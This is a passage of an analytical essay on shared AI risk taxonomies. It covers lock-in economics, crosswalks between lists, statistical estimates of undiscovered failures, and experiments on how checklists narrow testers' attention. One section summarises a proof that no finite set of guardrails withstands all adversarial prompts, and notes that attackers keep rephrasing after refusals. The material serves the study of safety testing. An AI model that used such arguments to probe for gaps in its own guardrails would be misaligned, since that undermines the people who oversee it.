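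The newcomers gain as a group from switching if the better categories are worth more than 2 units to each of them. But the old users lose 8 units each, or 160 in total, which equals another 2 units per newcomer. The switch therefore benefits the laboratories as a whole only if the better categories are worth more than 4 units to each newcomer. A newcomer that expects the other 79 to join the old list would have only 0.1 units of comparability on the new list instead of 10, so it switches only if the new categories are worth more than 9.9 units to it.

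| Value of the better categories to each newcomer | Best for all 100 laboratories | Newcomers who can agree on a plan | Newcomers who each expect the rest to choose the old list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old list | Old list | Old list |
| 3 | Old list | New list (excess momentum) | Old list |
| 6 | New list | New list | Old list (excess inertia) |
| 11 | New list | New list | New list |

The last column shows the familiar worry about lock-in. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a survey of this literature, repeats a comparison of users deciding whether to switch to penguins who want to dive for fish but would rather not go first, in case a predator is in the water. The column before it shows a less familiar worry. If the big laboratories agree to drop a list, a small company whose safety filter depends on it, or a charity with years of incident reports coded under it,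 may lose more than the laboratories gain.

Complete information can remove the inertia, as Farrell and Saloner showed in a 1985 paper. Suppose two laboratories each get 6 units from sharing an old list and would each get 9 from sharing a new one. A laboratory that switches alone gets 3, and one left alone on the old list gets 4. If the first laboratory knows all these numbers, it knows that the second will follow, because 9 is better than 4. The first therefore switches, the second follows, and neither uses the old list any longer.

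Suppose the first laboratory is unsure how much the second likes the new categories. Staying gives it 6 units, while moving gives it 9 if the second follows and 3 if it does not, so moving is better on average only if the chance of being followed is above 50%. If the second laboratory has the same doubt about the first, both can stay with the current categories even though each would have followed the other.

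Farrell and Klemperer find the argument from complete information fairly convincing for two groups. They trust it much less for many groups, since the first mover must rely on a long chain of others, each correctly predicting what the next will do. A very large user can shorten the chain, because its move changes the payoff for everyone else at once. This may help in AI, where a few laboratories and governments are big enough to start a change. Rapid growth also helps by making the installed base small compared with the number of newcomers.

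Discussion can reduce uncertainty, and standards bodies exist partly to provide a place for it. It works less well when the participants want different outcomes, because each side may hold out in the hope that the other will give in. The delay can use up much of what they stood to gain by agreeing.

Early users have an advantage because they can often choose a standard without thinking much about later users, who then have to take it into account. Economists call this the New Hampshire Theorem, after the state whose early presidential primary gives it unusual influence. Chatbot tests came before most tests of agents, which may be one reason a list such as AILuminate's fits single answers better than long tasks. Agent developers have more say in the lists that organisations are drafting now.

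### The value of waiting

A shared list brings benefits as soon as people adopt it, but waiting gives them a chance to find out that its categories are wrong. A small two-period example shows what the choice depends on.

If laboratories adopt a common list now, they gain 3 units in the first period from being able to compare results. In the second period a list with the right categories is worth 10 units and a list with the wrong ones is worth 4. If they wait, they get nothing in the first period, but they learn which categories are right and collect the full 10 in the second. Let p be the probability that today's categories are wrong, and suppose for the moment that nobody can change lists after adopting one:

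Adopt now: 3 + 10 − 6p = 13 − 6p

Wait: 10

Waiting is better than adopting today's categories if p, the probability that they are wrong, is greater than one half. A laboratory that puts p at 70%, for example, should hold off.

The answer changes if switching is possible. With a switching cost of 2 units, a mistake loses 2 units instead of 6, and adopting now is worth at least 11. That is more than waiting is worth, even if the categories are certain to be wrong. Doubts about a list therefore justify delay only if the switching cost is also high.

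Waiting is also worthwhile only if people learn something from it. In the version without switching, if laboratories that wait have only a 50% chance of discovering a mistake, waiting can at best break even, and only if the categories are certain to be wrong. A year's delay would be a poor choice if nobody used it to run open-ended tests or collect incident reports.

Narrowing complicates the case for adopting early and fixing mistakes later. Laboratories can correct a list only if somebody notices the problem, and a shared list may make this less likely. Even a list that is easy to change can do lasting damage if its users stop looking for problems. Suppose switching costs 2 units, but laboratories using the list notice a wrong category only half the time. A mistake then costs 2 units in half the cases and 6 in the other half, an average of 4. Adopting now is worth 13 − 4p, so waiting is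 better if p is above three quarters.

Farrell and Klemperer argue that markets tend to undervalue waiting, because most of the benefit goes to later users, who have no practical way to pay early users to hold off. Backers of rival standards may also race to establish theirs first. But adoption can also be too slow when users fear that nobody else will join. They also mention that participants' vested interests grow with time, which is a reason to agree quickly. A committee on agent risks may find it easier to settle on definitions before many of its members sell products based on their own.

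### Which kind of lock-in is a failure

Path dependence means that early choices affect the choices available later. It is common, and most of it is harmless. Liebowitz and Margolis divide it into three degrees, according to whether the early choice was a mistake and, if so, whether anyone could have avoided it.

In first-degree path dependence, the early choice lasts but does no harm. They give the example of someone who parts their hair on the left on a whim and keeps doing so for life. The order of categories in a risk list is probably like this, at least until somebody bases codes on it. The worked example with a lead of 5 is also first-degree, since neither list was better overall.

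In second-degree path dependence, people regret a choice because it turns out to be worse than an alternative, but they could not have known this when they made it. If a 2024 list for chatbots omits a failure of agents that was unforeseeable then, the omission is second-degree. Liebowitz and Margolis do not count such cases as inefficient, given what people knew at the time.

Third-degree path dependence is the real failure, because people could have recognised and reached a better outcome, either at the start or later, and did not. Laboratories would be in this position if most of them thought a revised list was worth switching to, but each kept the old one because it expected the others to keep it.

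Liebowitz and Margolis think such failures are rare, because they require somebody to know about the better standard and yet fail to profit from that knowledge. The owner of a better technology can offer early users a discount and recover the money from later ones, much as a landowner might offer low rent to the first firms in a new business district. Spulber goes further in *Unlocking Technology*, arguing that coordination among consumers removes technology lock-in altogether. The contrary view rests partly on famous cases, especially the QWERTY keyboard, whose history is disputed.

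The argument from ownership is weak for risk lists, because a nonprofit that gives its list away cannot recover a subsidy to early adopters from later users, however good the list becomes. Somebody else, perhaps a government or a foundation, would have to pay the early adopters' costs, such as relabelling old test data. The argument from coordination is stronger, because there are few main laboratories and they already meet in standards bodies.

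The treatment of second-degree cases is also somewhat too forgiving, at least where safety is concerned. Nobody in 2024 could have named every way agents would fail, but it was foreseeable that a list written then would miss some. Failing to leave room for additions could therefore be an avoidable mistake, even if none of the individual omissions were avoidable.

AILuminate's deliberate omission of social bias is harder to classify, because whether it was a failure depends on what a test format suited to bias would have cost. Liebowitz and Margolis treat the cost of arranging a change like any other cost. This is consistent, but it makes failures hard to find. If agreement is difficult enough to reach, a poor list that everyone dislikes can count as the best available.

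### Switching costs and crosswalks

Users of a risk list face several switching costs, and some, such as relabelling data, may be easier to reduce than the economic models suggest. MLCommons already uses AI models to label answers, and similar models could relabel a laboratory's archive under new definitions if the laboratory kept the answers and not just the scores.

Broken time series are harder to repair. A laboratory can run its current systems through a new test, but it may no longer have its older systems, and it cannot recover details missing from last year's incident reports. Legal references are harder still to fix, since relabelling cannot change a definition in a statute such as SB 53.

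In economic terms, crosswalks are converters, which give users of one standard some of the benefits of another. In the example with chatbot makers and agent developers, if a crosswalk preserves half the comparability between lists, a list needs a lead of 9 instead of 5 before everyone chooses it, and reaching that lead takes 81 newcomers on average instead of 25. If the crosswalk preserves three quarters, the figures are 17 and 289. With a perfect crosswalk, a lead makes no difference, and each company can use the list it prefers.

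In practice, crosswalks often work better in one direction than the other. OWASP's "unbounded consumption" covers attacks that ATLAS divides among several techniques. Testers can add up results recorded under those techniques to approximate the OWASP category, but they cannot split an OWASP total by technique without going back to the individual attacks. Testers who expect to change lists later would therefore benefit from recording results in more detail than the current list requires. A crosswalk also cannot supply a category that is missing from both lists.

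Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility because it gives smaller rivals access to their users, while firms with small networks tend to favour it. Every firm that would join a common standard must agree to it, so any of them can block it, but a single firm can build an adapter by itself. When two networks are the same size, neither has enough incentive to build one, since much of the benefit goes to the other network and to consumers.

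This prediction does not fit risk lists very well. OWASP's lists are among the most widely used in AI security, yet OWASP has expanded its mappings to other frameworks. As a nonprofit, it has no sales to protect, and a mapping may even bring it readers. The point about weak incentives seems more likely to apply. Somebody has to update a mapping each time either list changes, and the people who benefit mostly don't pay for the work.

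### Using several lists at once

Risk lists differ most from the standards in these models in that a laboratory can use several at once. Economists call using several networks multi-homing, and Farrell and Klemperer note that it reduces the losses of those who switch first. Using several risk lists can be easy enough to prevent lock-in altogether.

Suppose an agent developer values its favourite list by 4 extra units, as before, but can now add a second list at a loss of 3 units. Using both lets it keep the categories it likes and compare its results with everyone's. This leaves it 1 unit better off than using the popular list alone, however far behind its favourite has fallen. A lead of 5 therefore no longer causes lock-in, and both lists stay in use.

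Whether 3 units is a reasonable figure depends on how the laboratory uses the list. If the list serves as a vocabulary, adding a second one takes very little work, since a tester can attach two labels to the same failure almost as easily as one. Adding a second test suite takes more work. Developers can share the cost of writing prompts and training models to judge the answers, but each still has to run the tests and deal with the results. A pass mark is the hardest to duplicate, because a buyer who wants one grade may ignore a second, and a company subject to a law has to meet that law's definitions no matter how many other lists it uses.

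So the models probably exaggerate the danger of lock-in to a vocabulary and are more informative about pass marks and legal definitions. They also assume that a standard changes little after people adopt it, but a committee can copy a good category from a rival list, which gives users the improvement without switching. OWASP's lists and ATLAS both change in this way.

Such additions are easiest when the new category fits the existing test format. Testing long conversations instead of single answers, or the steps by which an agent causes harm instead of harmful content, would require new test items and a new scoring rule, and the new scores would not be comparable with the old ones. A test's format is therefore more likely to become locked in than its category names.

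Multi-homing does much less to reduce narrowing. Several lists cover more risks than one list does only if their gaps differ, and lists written by overlapping groups of people may have the same gaps. A laboratory that adds more test suites becomes less dependent on any one of them, but running them takes time, and on a fixed budget it may do less open-ended testing as a result.

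## Estimating what a shared list leaves out

Testers can't count the failures they have missed, but they can sometimes estimate the number from the pattern of the failures they found. Much of the method comes from ecology. In the early 1940s, after two years of trapping butterflies in British Malaya, the naturalist Alexander Corbet asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he could expect from a return trip. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) separates Corbet's question from two related ones, which are how likely the very next butterfly is to belong to a new species and how many species exist in total. Safety testers would like answers to both, but the probability is much easier to estimate than the total.

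### The chance that the next failure is new

The statistician I. J. Good published the standard estimate in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. If testers have observed n failures, and s kinds of failure have turned up exactly once, then:

chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ s ÷ n

Suppose users of an office assistant report 50 failures. The assistant emailed the wrong person 18 times, booked the wrong date 12 times, revealed a password 9 times and deleted a file 6 times. The other five failures were each of a kind reported only once, so s is 5 and the estimate is 5 ÷ 50, or 10%.

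Comparing each report with the other 49 shows why this works. Only the five one-offs describe a kind of failure that appears in no other report. A report picked at random therefore has a 5 in 50 chance of being new compared with the rest, and the next report should be new about as often.

An estimate based on 50 reports is imprecise. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's worst-case mean squared error at about 0.61 ÷ n, where n is the number of reports. With 50 reports, that is a typical error of 11 percentage points, which is larger than the 10% estimate itself. Reducing the error to about 1 point takes 5,000 reports. The estimate also doesn't measure how bad the new failures would be, or whether they belong to a few fairly rare kinds or to thousands of very rare ones.

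*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the estimate to fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program many generated inputs to try to make it crash. Böhme ran a fuzzer on a popular image library and treated each distinct path through the code as a species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had come up exactly once, so the chance that the next input would reveal a new path was about 7 in a million. After a day, that chance was below 1 in a million.

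Estimates of the total number of paths were much less steady. Böhme's figures imply an estimated total of about 6,400 after 12 hours and 5,200 after a day, but the fuzzer had found 5,392 by the end of the week. Böhme notes in a footnote that the statistics cover only inputs the fuzzer can generate from its starting files. If the fuzzer can never produce a certain kind of image, the estimated risk can fall almost to zero while the code that handles such images remains untested.

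Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, use reports from real users instead, so a bug counts for more if more people run into it. In simulated software with 20 equally common bugs, the estimated probability of a user encountering an undiscovered one averaged 29.3% after 25 reports, against a true figure of 27.7%. The estimate is an upper bound only on average. With 25 reports it matched or exceeded the true figure in 53% of samples, so a developer shouldn't treat it as a guarantee.

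They also warn that the method needs a record of every encounter with a bug. If a list has only one entry per bug, s equals n and the estimate is always 100%. An AI incident database that merges duplicate reports would have the same problem.

Researchers have begun to adapt these methods to AI. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops a version that stays valid however often testers check the result. This matters because testers who check after every test may stop at a lucky moment. The method applies to the mix of situations the system will meet after release. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) also includes situations that testers have seen too few times to judge how reliably the system handles them.

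A risk list can spoil the estimate without anyone noticing. Suppose the office assistant's developer sorts the same 50 reports under a taxonomy with entries for the four common failures and a fifth called "other". The five one-offs all go under "other", so no category has exactly one report, s is 0, and the estimated chance of a new kind of failure drops from 10% to zero. The estimate is also zero if the developer discards reports that fit no category.

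Estimates from benchmarks are also limited because designers decide how often each subject comes up. AILuminate gives every hazard category the same number of prompts, regardless of how often people ask about it. An estimate based on its results would apply to the next prompt from the same suppliers, which could be very different from a user's next question.

### Counting failures with two teams

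Two teams that search separately can estimate the total number of failures from how far their findings overlap. Biologists call this capture–recapture. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and see how many of a second catch carry marks. If one team finds n₁ failures, the other finds n₂, and m failures appear in both sets, then:

total number of failures ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

For example, team A finds 20 failures and team B finds 15, including 10 of A's. Team B has found half of the failures that A found. If it is just as good at finding the ones A missed, its 15 are about half of all the failures, and the total is about 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about 5 remain undiscovered.

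*A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*, by Briand, El Emam and Freimut, derives an estimate of the total number of failures from what two teams find. Let N be the true total, and let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that each team finds any given failure. The teams should find N × p₁ and N × p₂ failures, with N × p₁ × p₂ in common. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives N. This assumes that all failures are equally easy for a given team to find, and that one team finding a failure doesn't change the other team's chance of finding it.

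Software engineers have used the idea since the 1970s. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces it to Mills, who in 1972 proposed planting artificial defects in a program and measuring what share testers found. Critics objected that planted defects were much easier to find than real ones. In 1973 Basin used a second tester instead of planted defects, and in the early 1990s Eick and colleagues applied the method to software inspections, in which several people separately check the same document for defects.

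Briand and colleagues checked the method against requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects, using the findings of NASA software professionals. The estimates were generally too low. With three inspectors, even the version they recommend was typically 27% below the true number, and they concluded that no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, 1995) also reports underestimates.

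The NASA inspectors worked alone and followed no special reading technique, so a shared list did not cause the underestimate. A more likely reason is that some defects are easier to spot than others. Everyone tends to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap between their findings and makes the estimated total too low.

### When both teams search the same list

A shared list can make the underestimate much worse. Suppose an AI system has 60 failure modes, and a risk taxonomy lists 30 of them. Two teams search only for listed failures. Team A finds 20 and team B finds 18, with 12 in common. The formula gives:

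20 × 18 ÷ 12 = 30

The teams have found 26 different failures (20 + 18 − 12), so they believe 4 remain. In fact 34 remain: 4 listed failures and all 30 unlisted ones.

The formula gives the correct number of failures on the list. Within the list, the teams worked independently. A found two thirds of the entries and B found three fifths, so the overlap expected by chance is 12, which matches what they found. But across all 60 failures, the overlap expected by chance is 6, which would have given the correct estimate of 20 × 18 ÷ 6 = 60. Because the list directed both teams to the same half of the failures, the overlap doubled and the estimate was halved.

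More testing from the same list makes the teams more confident in their estimate but doesn't reduce its error. If both teams eventually find all 30 listed failures, the formula again gives 30, and they conclude that there is nothing left to find, as would a third team using the same list.

The example assumes that all listed failures are equally easy to find and that neither team looks beyond the list. Real testers sometimes come across unlisted failures, so the table changes the second assumption, and then gives the teams different lists. In every row, each team has a list of 30 failures. A has a two-thirds chance of finding each failure on its list, and B has a three-fifths chance. The numbers in the table are averages.

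| How the teams search | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both | Estimated total (true total 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same list, nothing else | 20 | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Same list, plus a 10% chance of finding each unlisted failure | 23 | 21 | 12.3 | 39 |
| Two lists with 24 entries in common | 20 | 18 | 9.6 | 38 |
| Two lists with 15 entries in common | 20 | 18 | 6 | 60 |
| Two lists with 5 entries in common | 20 | 18 | 2 | 180 |

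Searching a little outside the shared list improves the estimate, but it is still far too low. Two lists with 15 entries in common give the right answer, because that is the overlap to expect if two groups each picked half of the failures at random. Neither list is longer or better than the shared one, and 15 failures are still on neither, but the small overlap in the findings makes it possible to estimate how many are missing. If the lists share only 5 entries, the teams have in effect specialised, and the formula gives three times the true total.

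Real lists often have contributors and categories in common, so they probably resemble the row with 24 shared entries more than the row with 15. Two laboratories could therefore compare findings from lists with different names and still get an estimate that is much too low.

Statisticians who study hidden populations have the same difficulty. *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) mentions cancer registries that combine death certificates with hospital records. Severe cases are more likely to appear in both, so the two sources can overlap more than chance would suggest. The paper recommends reporting a range of estimates based on how strongly the sources might be related, and does this for the number of people who inject drugs in Brussels.

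For two teams, the range depends on the odds ratio, which compares team B's odds of finding a failure that A found with its odds of finding one that A missed. If the teams are independent, the ratio is 1. In the 60-failure example, A alone found 8 failures and B alone found 6, so:

failures still missing = odds ratio × (8 × 6 ÷ 12) = 4 × odds ratio

Teams that allowed for an odds ratio of up to 2 would report that as many as 8 failures might be missing. The true ratio is 8.5, which means 34 are missing, but the teams can't calculate that ratio from their results because they would need to know how many failures they both missed.

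Knowing why two sources overlap can help. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) describes two sources that each tend to cover a different region. The sources may be independent within each region even though they are related overall, so a statistician who knows where people live can correct for that relationship. But *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) warns that this kind of independence can't be tested. No correction works for the two AI teams, because they have no findings from the unlisted half.

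Shared terms are still useful after the search, because counting the overlap requires someone to recognise when two teams have found the same failure. In the NASA data, inspectors could describe the same defect differently or place it in different parts of a document, so two people removed duplicates from the findings. If the AI teams failed to match 3 of their 12 common findings, their estimate would wrongly rise from 30 to 40. Two teams could avoid both problems by searching without a common list and then agreeing on names for what they found.

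### A limit that applies to every list

The estimates so far assume that failures turn up at random. Attackers choose their inputs and change them after each refusal, so a low chance that an ordinary user meets a new failure is weak evidence that an attacker won't find one.

Vassilev, who also led NIST's 2025 attack taxonomy, offers a mathematical proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026) that defenders cannot close every gap in a system's guardrails. Guardrails are the rules and filters that stop a system from answering disallowed requests. According to NIST's June 2026 summary of the proof, "no finite set of guardrails" is universally robust against adversarial prompts.

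The proof adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which showed that a finite set of mathematical rules cannot prove every mathematical truth. Vassilev shows that any procedure for checking claims about disallowed prompts will fail to verify at least one true claim. One version of the proof covers prompts of unlimited length, and another covers the limited lengths that real systems accept.

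The proof relies on a claim about how long a program must be to produce a given prompt. That claim doesn't address whether the prompt is harmful, so a further step is needed to show that a harmful prompt can get past the guardrails. A finite filter could block every harmful prompt by refusing all requests, so the conclusion can only apply to guardrails that leave the system useful. It is plausible for those, because a request can be phrased in so many ways.

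The result is a good reason to distrust any claim that a system is secure because it passed a fixed set of tests. NIST concludes that developers should keep searching for new attacks, keep updating their guardrails and limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The proof doesn't give attackers a method for finding a prompt that works, or show how many harmful prompts get through or how often anyone would find one. Vassilev expects updates to make attackers' job harder, although more updates will always be needed.

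Any finite set of guardrails has this limit, whether one company wrote it or a hundred agreed on it, so the limit is not an argument against a shared list in particular. Laboratories' private lists would be incomplete too. A risk taxonomy also differs from a guardrail, so even if a taxonomy had a category for every possible harm, filters built from it could still let harmful requests through.

Laboratories that share a list are more likely to have gaps in the same places. If ten laboratories have different gaps, one may find a failure that the other nine missed and warn them, but if they all work from one list, they may all miss it. Vassilev notes in NIST's announcement that attackers who find a weakness in one company's system soon exploit it in others. A shared list helps once somebody discovers the failure, because adding one entry can prompt all ten laboratories to test for it, but that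 depends on at least one of them doing some open-ended testing.

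## Experiments on lists, attention and lock-in

Testers who work from a list might miss an unlisted failure because they never look for it, or because they look straight at it and don't notice it. Psychologists, software engineers and medical researchers have run experiments on both possibilities since the 1970s. None of these experiments involved AI systems, so the effects in AI testing could be weaker or stronger.

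### How much people think a list leaves out

In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they had published two years earlier. It used a fault tree, a diagram that branches from a breakdown into its possible causes, for a car that wouldn't start. One group of college students saw the full tree, with branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and mischief, plus a seventh category for "all other problems". Two other groups saw a tree missing three of the six named branches, with no sign that any had been removed. All the students estimated how many of every 100 delayed trips each category caused.

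On the full tree, students gave 19.5% to the starting system, 14.4% to ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to "all other problems". These add up to 46.8%, so students whose tree lacked the first three branches should have given about that much to "all other problems", but they gave it 14.0%. Most of the difference went to the branches they could still see. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26.4% to 43.2%.

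The researchers repeated the exercise with professional car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience. The table's last column shows how much of the necessary increase in "all other problems" each group made.

| Group | Missing branches | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the pruned tree | What it should have been | Part of the increase made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
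| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

Slovic and colleagues concluded that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. That seems a little harsh, since on the same pruned tree the mechanics made 41% of the increase needed to account for those branches, while the students made only 16%. But there were only 29 mechanics, and even they overlooked more than half of what was missing.

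The instructions had told everyone that the categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". Such a warning evidently does little, which is discouraging for benchmarks that print one beside their grades. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start. So a short list can shift attention among a system's parts and also make the whole system look more reliable.

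The experiment is only indirect evidence of narrowing, because the participants were estimating percentages rather than searching for faults. But people's beliefs about where the failures are affect where they look. A laboratory that divided 100 hours of testing according to the students' estimates would spend 14 hours on unlisted failures when it should spend 47.

### Why the missing causes stay out of mind

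The error has several possible explanations, which call for different remedies. People may not think of causes that nobody mentions, which psychologists call an availability effect. Or the categories may be ambiguous. The full tree lists "defective wiring" under ignition, but someone whose tree has no ignition branch could reasonably count bad wiring as a battery problem. In that case, a low figure for "all other problems" partly reflects how people classified the causes. People may also assume that whoever drew the tree would have included anything important.

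Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested availability, ambiguity and credibility as explanations for the error. They varied how credible the tree seemed by changing the story that came with it, and separately had people think up causes and sort causes into categories. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity that the tree's designers could not remove made it worse. Credibility explained none of the error. If the same holds for risk lists, labelling a list a draft will do little to make testers look beyond it, and reminding them of specific kinds of failure it omits should work better.

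*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* proposes another mechanism, in which people start by giving every listed event an equal share and then adjust too little for what they know. Its five studies found that this bias shrinks as people know more about the subject, though top experts in decision analysis still showed it. This bias probably contributes to the fault-tree results but can't fully explain them. A pruned tree has four categories, so an equal share is 25%. A student who started there and moved too little towards 46.8% would end up between the two, but the average was 14.0%, and the other two averages for pruned trees are also below 25%.

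When testers give each entry on a risk list an equal share of their effort, the way the list divides its subject affects how much testing each hazard gets. Suppose a team spreads 120 hours evenly over twelve hazards, one of which is weapons of mass destruction. Weapons get 10 hours. If the list had separate entries for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, there would be fifteen entries with 8 hours each, and weapons would get 32 hours, even though nobody had learned anything new about their danger. AILuminate builds this kind of equal division into the test itself.

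Laurette Dubé-Rioux and J. Edward Russo found in *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment* (1988) that managers also underestimated the missing branches, but the error was smaller when they had to generate additional causes themselves.

A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), suggests that this remedy can backfire. Among people who knew relatively little about the subject, those who had to produce more reasons for a failure gave "all other problems" a smaller share than those who had to produce fewer. Thinking of many reasons was difficult, and they seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that few were left. People who knew more based their estimates on the causes they had come up with, which fits the managers' improvement. An experienced red team might therefore benefit from spending an hour writing down unlisted failures, but new recruits who struggled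 to think of ten could conclude that the list was nearly complete.

### Searching with a checklist

In 1995 Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili published an experiment in which people had to search for faults. The participants were 48 graduate students in computer science, in 16 teams of three. They inspected requirements specifications, the documents that set out what a piece of software must do, for a water-level monitor and a car's cruise control. The monitor's specification contained 42 known faults and the cruise control's contained 26. All of these faults had arisen naturally, either in the original documents or when the researchers adapted them.

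Every participant received a taxonomy of eight fault categories, such as missing functionality and inconsistent information. Some teams got only the taxonomy, while others also got a checklist of detailed questions taken from several industrial checklists. In the remaining teams, each of the three members followed a different "scenario", a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of fault. Participants read the document alone for up to two hours, then met as a team to compile a single report.

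Porter and Votta's *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections* reports both the students' results and those of a 1998 replication with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies. The table shows the average percentage of known faults that a team found.

| Method | Students, water level | Students, cruise control | Professionals, water level | Professionals, cruise control |
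|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 57% | 45% | 43% | 33% |
| Taxonomy only | 43% | 31% | 24% | 27% |
| Taxonomy and checklist | 41% | 24% | 17% | 15% |

The checklist did not help either group. Students who used it did slightly worse, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Professionals who used it did significantly worse than those with only the taxonomy, finding an average of about 7 faults instead of 10 in the first document and 4 instead of 7 in the second. These differences are large, but each average comes from just two teams.

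The kind of question on the checklist may explain the result. "Are all interfaces clearly defined?" identifies a concern but not how to check it. Porter and Votta argue that such general questions leave reviewers without a systematic method. Many risk lists have the same weakness, with headings such as "Privacy" but no way to test for the problem. An instruction to put a false home address in an agent's inbox and see whether the agent passes it to a stranger is closer to a scenario.

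Porter, Votta and Basili found that scenario users did no worse than the others on faults their scenarios didn't target, even though each was looking for only one class of fault. This suggests that narrow instructions did not blind them to other faults. The team totals are consistent with this. The scenarios covered only about half of the faults on the checklist, yet the best student team found 31 of the 42 faults (74%) in the water-level document, so at least ten of those it found must have been untargeted. The replication did not repeat the comparison, so the result applies only to students.

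The experiment also provides little evidence about failures that are missing from a list. Some of the faults were outside the checklist, but all of the faults fell under the taxonomy, which even the "unaided" reviewers had, so the experiment compared three ways of using a list. Because the scenarios gave teams a procedure and also gave each member a different job, the experiment can't separate the benefits of the two. Teams that began with scenarios had to keep using them in the second round, to stop what they had learned from affecting the other methods. Porter and Votta concede that those teams may have been more able to begin with.

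When the professionals met after the search, their teams found new faults amounting to 5.0% of the total on average, but left out 6.7% that a member had already found. Colleagues may have talked a reviewer out of a real fault, or the reviewer may have forgotten how to reconstruct it. Unlisted failures seem especially easy to lose, because the person who found one has no agreed definition to point to. If an experiment counted only final reports, faults lost in the meeting would look like faults the search had missed.

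### Looking for one thing and missing another

In 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe published the best-known evidence on whether radiologists notice unexpected objects in medical images. They asked 24 experienced radiologists to look for lung nodules (small growths that can be cancerous) in five CT scans with about ten nodules each. In the last scan they inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, 20 of the 24 did not report seeing the gorilla, although they spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it. Eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

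This is inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view while concentrating on another task. Expertise offers limited protection. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* notes that the radiologists did slightly better than novices in the same experiment, none of whom saw the gorilla, but its own research found that expertise can also make the blindness worse.

A gorilla in a lung scan is an unusual test of medical skill, and missing it harms no patient. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found five studies of the phenomenon in radiology, some of which used findings that mattered to the patient. In one of these, *The Invisible Breast Cancer* (2021), Lauren Williams and colleagues asked 50 radiologists to look for lung nodules in a series of scans, the last of which also showed a breast mass about 9 centimetres across. Two thirds missed the mass. In a follow-up,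 30 other radiologists looked for a broader range of abnormalities, and only 3% missed it.

The difference between 66% and 3% is close to the comparison needed to test for narrowing, because both groups saw the same mass but had different instructions. It strongly suggests that an expert given a narrow assignment can miss something serious. However, the broader instruction probably worked much like a longer list, so the result is stronger evidence against looking for a single thing than against having categories. A rater who checks a chatbot's answer for all twelve of AILuminate's hazards may be more like the group given the broader instruction.

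The review also describes a related effect, in which radiologists who notice one abnormality in an image become less likely to notice others. Similarly, someone reading an AI agent's log might find a leaked password, mark the run as a privacy failure and miss that the agent also deleted a backup. This could happen even if both failures were on the list, but the reader would be more likely to miss the deletion if it wasn't.

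Results from scans may exaggerate the problem for written answers. The radiologists were moving quickly through hundreds of images, while a rater has to read most of the words in a few paragraphs to judge them. Long agent logs are more like the scans, because nobody can read thousands of lines with equal care.

### Checklists in diagnosis

Medical checklists also have clear benefits. *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help* summarises earlier studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis and then used a checklist to review it. They made fewer errors in reading electrocardiograms and in diagnosing common heart valve diseases by examination, and the relative benefit was similar at every level of expertise. The checklists may have helped partly because the clinicians formed their own view first.

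In *An Investigation of Diagnostic Accuracy and Confidence Associated with Diagnostic Checklists*, therapists diagnosed mental disorders from written cases. Those who used checklists made fewer false diagnoses than those who relied on their own judgement, but they more often missed a disorder that was present. The checklist users were also more confident in their decisions.

Those missed diagnoses aren't examples of narrowing, because the checklists covered the disorders. The more likely cause is that strict criteria make people reluctant to name a problem that doesn't quite meet them. A rater who follows a written hazard policy to the letter could likewise pass an answer they would have failed using ordinary judgement. The extra confidence is especially worrying for safety testing because a team that feels surer of its results is less likely to keep looking for problems.

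### An experiment with AI red teamers

The studies above suggest how to make a comparison between AI red teamers with and without a risk list more convincing.

The first difficulty is that unlisted failures may be harder to find than listed ones. Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) offer a way around this in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*. They randomly assigned 90 advanced medical students to different conditions and gave some of them a list of 17 possible diagnoses. The list contained the correct diagnosis for some patients but not for others. The broad result, given in the title, is that such lists reduce errors unevenly, which an average over all patients would have concealed.

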